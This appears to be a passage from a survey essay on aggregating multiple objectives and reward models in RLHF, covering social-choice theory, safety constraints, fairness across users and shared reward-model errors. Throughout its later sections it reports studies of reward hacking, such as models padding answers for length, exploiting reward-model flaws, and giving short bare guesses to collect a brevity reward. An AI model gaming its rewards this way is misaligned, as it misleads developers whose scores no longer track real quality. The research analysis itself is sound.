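Economists have debated the same choice since the 1960s, but with people instead of objectives. In 1967 Peter Diamond considered an item that only one of two people, Ann or Ben, can have. Giving it to Ann produces utilities of (1, 0), and giving it to Ben produces (0, 1). If their utilities have equal weight, these outcomes are equally good, so by independence a coin toss between them is as good as giving the item to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a fair chance, so he rejected independence for social choices.

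Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who decide on behalf of others are not exempt from the axioms of rational choice. If anything, he thought, they should meet a higher standard than in their private affairs.

Some later writers, including Marc Fleurbaey in 2010, agree with Harsanyi about the axioms but reject his Pareto condition instead. A planner who dislikes inequality knows that the coin toss will leave one person with nothing, whichever side it lands on. Fleurbaey therefore evaluates each final distribution by the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, and averages these levels over the possible outcomes. He defers to unanimous preferences about gambles only in special cases, such as when everyone is sure to end up equally well off.

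Diamond's reason for randomising applies to neither prompts nor objectives, because nobody owes either a fair chance. Hayes and colleagues write that "objectives are not agents". They criticise researchers who treat objectives as voters or bargainers, because the resulting compromise may have little to do with what the user wants.

Fleurbaey's reason for looking at final outcomes applies even more strongly to prompts than to a single coin toss. A developer whose model answers a million prompts knows fairly well what mix of responses it will produce. Under the alternating policy, about 500,000 responses will be unsafe. The averages describe actual answers, so a developer who dislikes that mix can't defend the policy by hoping for a better one.

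Harsanyi's defence of independence also applies here. How a model should respond to a request for a weapon does not seem to depend on how many recipes it supplied that day. The main difference is who bears the consequences, because refusing one user does not help someone whom another user poisons.

### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

A limit on average harm, as in Safe RLHF, is an ex ante rule that allows this kind of offsetting. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call it "safety compensation". In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, where any cost above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero although the second answer is unsafe.

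They also produced the problem in training. They started from a model whose average cost was already below zero but whose responses were unsafe nearly half the time. Training with a limit on the average did not make it any safer. Their own method, RePO, reduced the number of unsafe responses. It trains on

R(x, y) − λ·max( C(x, y), 0 ),

where R is helpfulness and C is cost. A very safe response earns no credit that could offset an unsafe one. The multiplier λ rises as long as the policy produces unsafe responses and never falls, though it has a ceiling.

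Peng and colleagues tested RePO on two models. They used the cost model from training to classify responses as safe or unsafe, and used GPT-4 for a second evaluation on a largely different set of prompts.

| Model and method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before training | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
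| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B before training | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Alpaca results fit the explanation well. The two trained models have similar average costs, but the Safe RLHF model gives unsafe responses more than twice as often as the RePO model (9.4% against 3.9%). The comparison is not fully controlled, however, because for Alpaca the researchers used a model released by Safe RLHF's developers, and it may differ in other ways. On Llama, RePO also lowered the average cost much further, so some of its advantage there may come from stronger pressure toward safety in general. GPT-4 still rated more than a quarter of responses unsafe after RePO.

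For any fixed λ, RePO's reward is an ordinary ex post reward and a weighted sum. It adds helpfulness to a transformed safety score that is flat on the safe side of zero, much like an extreme version of the Inada transformation. The method therefore keeps expected utility but gives up Pareto indifference for raw costs. Two answers with costs of −2.5 each incur no penalty, while two with costs of −10 and 5, which have the same average, incur an average penalty of 2.5λ. RePO still trades safety for helpfulness, since a large enough gain in R can outweigh the penalty for an unsafe answer. A complete ban on unsafe answers would need an unlimited λ, and Peng and colleagues concede that finding a model that meets such a ban may be impossible.

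*Certifiable Safe RLHF* objects that limiting the cost of every response would make training focus on the single worst violation, which it calls brittle. Its own penalty is proportional to max(E[C], 0), while RePO's is proportional to E[max(C, 0)]. Certifiable Safe RLHF averages the costs before setting negative values to zero, and RePO averages them afterwards, so the answers that cost −10 and 5 incur no penalty under Certifiable Safe RLHF. The objection is sound for a strict limit on every response, but it has less force against RePO's penalty for a given λ. That penalty averages the violations, so a single extreme response among thousands has only a small effect.

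### Uncertain averages and bad tails

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* addresses a different problem, the uncertainty in estimating the average cost. Its test checks whether an upper confidence bound on that average is within the limit, and if a model fails, the method returns no model. To make passing more likely, training uses a stricter constraint, under which the average cost plus a multiple of the costs' standard deviation must stay within the limit.

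The researchers ran the method 30 times on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with 1,000 training examples each time and a permitted failure rate of 10%. It never returned a model that broke the limit. This is consistent with the guarantee, but 30 successes could also occur fairly easily if the true failure rate were several per cent. In single trials on a 3-billion-parameter model, Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while the high-confidence method met all five. GPT-4 judged the high-confidence model's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 prompts and more harmful on 29.

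The guarantee covers only the average. If half of 400 test responses have a cost of −10 and the other half have a cost of 5, the 90% upper bound on the average is about −2.0, so the model passes with half its responses unsafe. The standard deviation term discourages such spread during training, but it exists to allow for estimation error, so its multiplier shrinks as the samples grow. The researchers also trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without Safe RLHF's extra terms for safe and unsafe labels, so a limit of zero doesn't mean the same thing for every prompt. The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in training, which people looking for weaknesses will not do.

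Other methods focus on the worst responses. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average reward in the worst fraction α of cases. According to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), Chaudhary and colleagues introduced it into RLHF in 2024 by scoring a policy on the worst α of its responses to each prompt. Suppose 90% of a policy's responses to a prompt earn a reward of 2 and the rest earn −8. Its average reward is 1, which is higher than that of a policy that always earns 0.5. With α = 0.1, the first policy's CVaR is −8 and the second's is 0.5, so the ranking reverses.

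A standard formula shows how CVaR relates to an ordinary reward:

CVaR = max over t of { t − E[ max(t − Z, 0) ] / α },

where Z is the reward of a random response. For a fixed threshold t, the quantity in brackets is the average of a transformed reward, which has a slope of 1/α below t and is flat above it. But the best t depends on the policy, and this makes CVaR violate independence. With α = 0.5, a certain reward of 0 and an even chance of 0 or 4 both have a CVaR of 0. Mixed evenly with a certain reward of 4, they have CVaRs of 0 and 2.

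With a tail measure, order matters even for a weighted sum. A developer can measure the risk on each objective and then combine the results, or combine the scores and then measure the risk. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) treats the two orders in reinforcement learning as special cases of this wider choice. Suppose the tail measure is the average of the worst half of each policy's scores over all prompts, and the weights are 0.5 and 0.5. The alternating policy's worst half averages 0 on helpfulness and 0 on safety, for a total of 0. If the developer combines the scores first, every response has a total of 0.5, so the worst half also averages 0.5. The steady policy gets 0.4 in both orders, so it wins only when the developer measures the risk first.

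*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) describes how RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. The method aims for first-order stochastic dominance over a reference policy, which means that for every cost level, the share of responses above that level should be no higher than the reference policy's. A model whose responses are split equally between costs of −10 and 5 cannot dominate one whose responses always cost −2.5, because half of the first model's responses cost more than zero. A developer can give more weight to the part of the distribution that contains the worst responses. The paper reports better robustness to safety violations than methods based on average cost, with competitive helpfulness. How strict the constraint is depends on the reference policy. If 20% of the reference policy's responses are unsafe, a policy with the same share of unsafe responses can still satisfy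 the constraint.

### Users whom the average hides

Users are people, so Harsanyi's theorem applies to them in its original form, and so do the fairness objections to it. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, warn that one reward model for everyone can favour the majority in the data and neglect minorities. Suppose 80% of users prefer blunt feedback on their writing and 20% prefer gentle feedback. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all their choices scores the blunt response 1.4 points higher. A policy trained on that reward with a small KL penalty then gives almost everyone blunt feedback, including the users who dislike it.

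Park and colleagues propose fitting a reward model to each person's comparisons and then combining the models. They consider the sum and leximin, a rule that compares policies by their worst-off user, then by the next worst-off if those tie, and so on. An invented example compares the sum with the minimum and with the average logarithm, which lies between them.

| Policy | Majority (80% of users) | Minority (20%) | Average | Minimum | Average logarithm |
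|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority first | 9 | 1 | 7.40 | 1 | 1.76 |
| Compromise | 7 | 5 | 6.60 | 5 | 1.88 |
| Near equality | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.18 | 5.1 | 1.64 |

Maximizing the average selects the policy that serves a fifth of users badly. Maximizing the minimum selects near equality, which gives each minority user 0.1 points more than the compromise does but each majority user 1.8 points less. Maximizing the average logarithm selects the compromise, which most developers would probably choose here too.

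Rules that favour the worst-off can't rely on comparison data alone, because each user's scores include an arbitrary constant and so don't show who is worst off. Adding 5 to all the minority's scores leaves the ranking by average unchanged, but the option with the highest minimum score changes from near equality to the compromise. A developer who wants to protect the worst-served users has to anchor the scores to something that means the same for everyone, such as an absolute rating of satisfaction. These constants don't affect the ranking by sum, but the units of different users' scores must still be comparable.

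Hayes and colleagues describe a weaker test that does not commit a developer to one welfare function. It compares policies by the running totals of their users' utilities, added from lowest to highest. A policy Lorenz-dominates another if none of its running totals is lower and at least one is higher. For four majority users and one minority user, the running totals are 1, 10, 19, 28 and 37 under the majority-first policy and 5, 12, 19, 26 and 33 under the compromise. Neither dominates, so the test leaves the choice open. It rules out policies that are needlessly unequal but does not determine how much total benefit to give up for equality.

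It also matters whether the same users always get the poor responses. Suppose one response in five scores 1 and the others score 9. If the poor responses are spread evenly, each user averages 7.4. If they all go to the same fifth of users, those users average 1 and the rest average 9. The overall average and the distribution of scores are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on overall averages or individual responses can't distinguish them. A rule that takes the logarithm of each user's average score, then averages the results over users, gives 2.00 in the first case and 1.76 in the second.

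This suggests treating users and responses differently. Averaging within a user is reasonable because one person's good and mediocre answers largely balance out over hundreds of conversations, but a good answer for one user does not make up for a bad answer to another. Repeated use also removes much of the conflict between Diamond and Harsanyi, because a policy that spreads its failures evenly gives users similar results in the end, not just a fair chance beforehand. Serious harm is an exception, because years of good advice do not make up for an answer that leads someone to take a fatal dose, and only a penalty on individual responses addresses that.

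A developer can sometimes avoid choosing between groups. Park and colleagues also propose grouping users with similar preferences and training a reward model for each group, since one person rarely supplies enough data to train an individual model. Takakura and colleagues train a single model, assuming that a later step will select among several of its responses. In their example, a response is a number y between 0 and 1. One reward is 1 − y², which is highest at 0, and the other is 1 − (1 − y)², which is highest at 1. The best policy for the equally weighted sum always chooses 0.5, which scores 0.75 on both rewards. If each user instead sees two responses and keeps the one they prefer, the best policy chooses y uniformly at random, and the average reward is about 0.83 for both groups.

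All these rules assume that users report their preferences honestly. A user can gain influence over a sum by exaggerating how much they prefer one response, or over the minimum by claiming to be badly served. Park and colleagues use ideas from auction theory to design a mechanism that makes truthful reporting each person's best strategy. It requires people to assign probabilities to the possible responses, which is harder than picking the better of two.

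## Whether agreement among imperfect reward models means improvement

Even if people report their preferences honestly, a reward model measures its objective with some error. Two Pareto conditions that sound alike then need separate arguments:

- For objectives: if one policy does better than another on every true objective, it is better overall.
- For scores: if one policy has a higher average score than another on every reward model, it is better overall.

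A developer with a complete list of objectives can hardly deny that a response is better if it does better on every objective. But training on a weighted sum with positive weights relies on a response being better whenever every reward model scores it higher, because the total rises whenever every score does. This second condition can fail even when the first holds.

### How every score can rise while the answers get worse

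Reward models often share errors. Suppose annotators tend to favour longer answers when judging both helpfulness and factuality. Padding an answer then raises both scores without making it more useful or accurate. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) calls the exploitation of length the best-documented kind of reward hacking in RLHF.

The reward models may also all leave out something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a system an objective that includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resource. The paper proves that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level in that state. Otherwise the system could reduce that attribute further and use the freed resource to raise one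 the objective includes.

In their example, a platform values ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being equally, and the squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. The ranking system optimises only revenue and engagement quality. The following figures are illustrative and assume that no attribute can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
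|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 17.6 |
| Midway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

Revenue and engagement rise throughout, but the total stops rising midway. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss has no limit if, roughly, the unmentioned attributes can fall without limit and no amount of the others can make up for it.

These results depend on competition between the attributes. A language model does not have to become less accurate to become more polite, so leaving factuality out of the objective does not necessarily drive factuality to its minimum. But a detailed, confident answer is easier to produce if the details need not be true, so a helpfulness score may rise as factuality falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend updating the objective as optimisation proceeds. A developer could do this by adding a reward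 model for an omitted quality when that quality starts to decline.

Training itself can also make errors grow. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models on its comparisons, and optimised against those. Past a certain point, further optimisation lowered the gold score.

An invented example shows how this can happen. For 999 in 1,000 of the starting model's responses to a prompt, the score equals the true value, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The other 1 in 1,000 exploit a flaw in the reward model. Their true value is −2, but their scores follow a normal distribution with mean 4 and variance 1. The exponential formula gives the best policy for each size of the KL penalty.

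| β | Share of responses that exploit the flaw | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 5.2% | 1.21 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 5.00 | −1.00 |

As the penalty weakens, the reward model's score keeps rising, but the true value rises and then collapses. If a second reward model had the same flaw, its score would rise too.

A single reward model can even rank one response below another that all its annotators consider worse. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, assume that each annotator's reward and the fitted reward are both weighted sums of a response's features. They prove that all reasonable methods of fitting the reward model by minimising a loss can violate unanimity in this way. Because the fitted reward is restricted to this form, matching many other comparisons better may require getting one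 pair wrong. Micha (2025), in a summary with the same title, confirms that the Bradley–Terry method has this problem and describes a voting rule that avoids it.

### The same error in two scores

A developer who knows how the errors behave can correct for them, but the correction may give a reward model a negative weight. Suppose the true values u₁ and u₂ of a response are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The two scores contain the same error e, which also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of both values:

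r₁ = u₁ + e and r₂ = u₂ + e.

All three quantities follow normal distributions, and the developer's goal is 3u₁ + u₂.

The best estimate of the goal starts with the error. The difference r₁ − r₂ contains no trace of e, so all the information about e comes from the sum r₁ + r₂ = u₁ + u₂ + 2e. This sum has a variance of 6 and a covariance of 2 with e, so the best estimate of e is (r₁ + r₂)/3. Subtracting it from each score gives

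estimate of u₁ = (2/3)r₁ − (1/3)r₂, and estimate of u₂ = (2/3)r₂ − (1/3)r₁.

Three times the first plus the second is

estimate of 3u₁ + u₂ = (5/3)r₁ − (1/3)r₂.

Suppose one response scores 0.1 higher than another on r₁ and 1 higher on r₂. Both reward models score it higher, and the sum 3r₁ + r₂ is 1.3 points higher, but the best estimate of its value is about 0.17 lower. The higher r₂ score suggests that both u₂ and e are higher. If e is higher and r₁ is almost the same, u₁ is probably lower. The estimate of u₂ is 0.63 higher and the estimate of u₁ is 0.27 lower, but the difference in u₁ matters more because u₁ has three times the weight.

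The weight on r₂ is negative because the second score is useful mainly as a measurement of the error in the first, not because the second objective is bad. For this goal, the best estimate has a correlation of 0.68 with the true value, compared with 0.62 for 3r₁ + r₂. Ignoring the second reward model gives 0.67, which is better than weighting it by the importance of its objective.

The sign of the weight on r₂ depends on the size of the shared error and on the goal. If the goal puts weights of 3 and 1 on the true values u₁ and u₂, the weight on r₂ is negative only when the shared error's variance is above one half. If the developer values u₁ and u₂ equally, both scores get a weight of 1/3. If the goal's weights are 3 and 1 but the two errors are independent, each with variance 1, the scores get weights of 3/2 and 1/2, which keeps the goal's 3-to-1 ratio.

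Pareto indifference for scores still holds in this example because the estimate is a weighted sum of r₁ and r₂. Two policies with the same average r₁ and the same average r₂ have the same average estimate. Pareto preference for scores fails because one weight is negative. This is consistent with Harsanyi's theorem, which allows weights of any sign if the only Pareto condition is indifference. The developer's goal meets both conditions for the true objectives because their weights, 3 and 1, are positive.

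The estimate remains correct during training if training changes how often each pair of scores occurs but not the mix of good and bad responses behind that pair. The best policy under a KL penalty has this property because it changes a response's probability only according to its scores. But with β = 1, the best policy for the estimate raises the average of u₁ by 5/3 and lowers the average of u₂ by 1/3. The developer gets more of the overall goal in exchange for a small loss on the less important objective.

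### When the best estimate is not a weighted sum

The best estimate is linear in the scores when the true values and errors are jointly normal, but it need not be linear otherwise. In the example of the flaw, a moderately high score suggests that the response is good, while a very high one probably means that it exploits the flaw.

| Score | Chance that the response exploits the flaw | Best estimate of true value |
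|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost zero | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 5% | 2.74 |
| 4 | 75% | −0.49 |
| 5 | 99% | −1.96 |

A developer with this information should reward higher scores only up to about 3. Pareto indifference for scores then fails as well. A response certain to score 3 has an estimated value of 2.74, while one with an even chance of scoring 2 or 4 has the same average score but an estimated value of about 0.75.

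This gives the developer no reason to stop adding the true objectives. If the goal is w₁u₁ + w₂u₂, its best estimate is w₁ times the best estimate of u₁ plus w₂ times the best estimate of u₂. But each of those estimates can be a nonlinear function of all the scores. For example, a low factuality score may be a sign that invented details have inflated the helpfulness score. The best way to combine the scores can therefore involve thresholds and interactions, even when the objectives themselves should simply be added.

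This gives a different justification for the transformations some researchers apply to scores. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell apart two responses that both almost always beat the reference, and the log-sigmoid largely ignores such differences. Unlike the estimate in the table, however, the log-sigmoid never gives a higher score a lower reward.

It is difficult to find out where the scores stop being reliable. In the example, only about one in 1,900 of the starting model's responses scores above 4, so a developer who checks a few hundred of those responses would probably see no problem. The developer needs fresh human judgements of responses from the trained policy, which get high scores much more often.

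### Combining rewards that may be wrong

A developer who does not know how the errors behave can treat the true reward as uncertain. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) consider two learned reward functions that conflict, so at least one must be wrong. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast, but her past choices suggest she prefers cake. They look for a distribution over possible true rewards, so that an agent can act on what it knows and keep its options open until it learns more.

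Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) combines the behaviour that the two rewards produce instead of the rewards themselves. It draws a random proportion b and simulates an agent that, in each trial, follows the first reward with probability b and the second otherwise. It then finds a single reward function that explains the mixed behaviour. Repeating this with different values of b gives a distribution over reward functions.

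Every reward in the distribution leads to behaviour that is, on average, a mixture of what the two original rewards produce. So following any of these rewards always does at least as well, by the true reward, as following the worse of the two originals.

A sum of the two rewards has no such guarantee. Suppose three responses score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7, 7), and the third is much worse than the others but gets both its scores from a flaw the reward models share. Training on either reward alone would avoid the third response, but training on the sum would favor it because it has the highest total. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore connect Harsanyi's theorem with adding rewards only when the utility functions are correctly specified.

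Krasheninnikov and colleagues' kitchen simulation shows that the right behaviour depends on how much the agent should trust agreement between the rewards. One reward gives 3 points for cake, the other gives 3 points for toast, and both give 1 point for pasta. Cake and toast both require turning the flour into dough, while pasta requires unused flour. If at least one reward is right about what to make, the agent should prepare dough and wait, as MIRD does. A variant, MIRD-IF, allows each reward to be wrong about each food separately. Pasta could then be the best choice, so the agent should leave the flour alone. No method can do both, and the researchers describe this as a trade-off between using what the rewards agree on and protecting against their errors.

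Neither version protects against an error that both rewards share. If both rewards overvalue long answers by the same amount, every reward that MIRD-IF uses to generate behaviour does too. The method also requires a simulation of the environment and has been shown to work only on a toy problem, so it is not a ready alternative to the sum for language model developers.

### Early experiments with combined rewards and ensembles

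In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024, first released in 2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues ran what they believe was the first study of over-optimisation with a combined reward. They used two rewards to train GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They judged overall quality by averaging several other measures of wording and diversity.

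When the researchers trained on either reward alone, quality rose at first and then fell. They call the score at which quality starts to fall the proxy point. They also estimated which pair of scores gave the highest quality, and this pair differed from the two separate proxy points. They attribute the difference to correlation between the rewards. A developer therefore can't find the safe range of each reward model by testing it alone.

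Their best method used constraints to hold each score at its target instead of maximising it. The weight on a score can become negative when the score overshoots its target, which is a different reason from the one in the example with normal errors. This method beat a weighted sum whose weights the researchers had chosen after ten trial runs, and it was more stable when training lasted three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results. The study used one small model and no human ratings, but it is direct evidence that higher scores on both rewards can mean lower quality.

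Researchers have also trained several reward models, called an ensemble, for the same objective. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists three ways to combine their scores: averaging them, taking the lowest, and weighting them by uncertainty. The last two treat disagreement as a sign of error, so they are not simple sums.

Averaging reward models reduces only the errors that differ between them. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a part shared by all the models and an independent part, both with variance 1. The variance of the average error is 2 with one model and 1.2 with five, and it never falls below 1 however many models the developer adds.

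*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that ensembles reduce overoptimization. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles did better than single reward models, and that they worked best when the members differed from the start of pretraining, not only in fine-tuning. But some reward hacking remained because all the members made similar errors. Members trained on the same comparisons can share the biases in those comparisons, so their agreement is weaker evidence of improvement than agreement among the same number of independent models would be.

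Reward models for different objectives may have more varied errors. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that training an image generator on several rewards delayed reward hacking and made it less severe. Training on only an automated test of whether images matched their prompts often produced simplified pictures with missing backgrounds. With several rewards, such shortcuts could still dominate after enough training. A KL penalty mostly delayed them, and models trained with and without it behaved similarly at similar rewards.

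### Rising totals and falling accuracy

In more recent experiments on language models, the total reward rose while the most important objective got worse. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on mathematics problems with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. In one run, the model learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers. Between steps 35 and 40, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

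Their own method changes the weights during training, giving more weight to rewards that are low, unstable or no longer improving. These are the average results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three mathematics benchmarks, out of 100:

| Model | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
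| Changing weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Yuan and colleagues blame the weighted sum for treating different combinations of scores as equal. But the model trained with fixed weights has the highest average of the three scores, which is what equal weights reward. Anyone who prefers the last model gives accuracy more than equal weight, and the main comparison includes no fixed weights that favour accuracy. On a second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, equal weights improved all three measures and raised accuracy from 8.5 to 15.9.

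The wrong weights may be only part of the explanation. Under equal weights, a correct answer in the right format and length earns 3 points, and a wrong one earns at most 2. If the model can solve a problem within the length limit but loses accuracy anyway, training has failed to find the best policy even for those weights. Once almost every sampled answer is short and wrong, training has few correct answers to learn from.

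In *Multi-Reward Hacking* (October 2026), Li and colleagues combined a reward for correct mathematics answers with one for responses shorter than 200 tokens. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on several versions of the reward.

| Reward | Problems solved within four attempts | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
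| Correctness 0.9, brevity 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 |
| Brevity counted only for correct answers | 58.1% | 175 |

They explain the collapse with a simple model. A quick guess always earns the brevity reward, while a serious attempt earns the correctness reward only with probability ρ. If no response can earn both rewards and the two are weighted equally, the guess has the higher expected total unless ρ is 1. They prove that an idealised version of GRPO then moves to the guess from any starting point. The same result holds for every rule for combining the two rewards that treats them symmetrically and gives credit for earning just one.

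With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the serious attempt has the higher expected total whenever ρ is above 1/9, so a small weight on brevity should still favor serious attempts on all but the hardest problems. Li and colleagues attribute the failure of this small weight partly to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If no response in a group is correct, the rewards are 0 for long answers and 0.1 for short ones. After the division, the advantages are the same as for rewards of 0 and 1, so making the weight small has no effect. The main comparison doesn't test unequal weights without this division, so it is not evidence against the weighted sum itself.

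Other ways of combining the rewards also failed in this test. Normalising each reward separately, as Ichihara and colleagues propose, produced a model that solved 21.7% of the problems, and rewarding only answers that were both correct and brief produced one that solved 21.9%. On programming tasks, adding a reward for fast programs to the reward for correct ones lowered the share of problems solved from 59.3% to 35.0%, below the starting model's 45.9%.

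The version in the last row of the table requires the developer to know which reward to trust. Li and colleagues choose it by training briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that changes the model least. This method selected correctness in every test, but a small change doesn't prove that a reward is good. A reward that gave every response the same score would leave the model unchanged, so the method would always select it. The brevity and speed rewards were artificial, so these experiments don't show how often learned reward models for helpfulness and safety cause a similar collapse.

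The model trained with equal weights scored higher than the starting model on both rewards. It solved about three times as many problems, and its answers were more than 50 times shorter. But neither reward measured whether the model showed its work, and it had stopped working through the problems. It was giving bare guesses, which are useless to someone who needs to check the reasoning.
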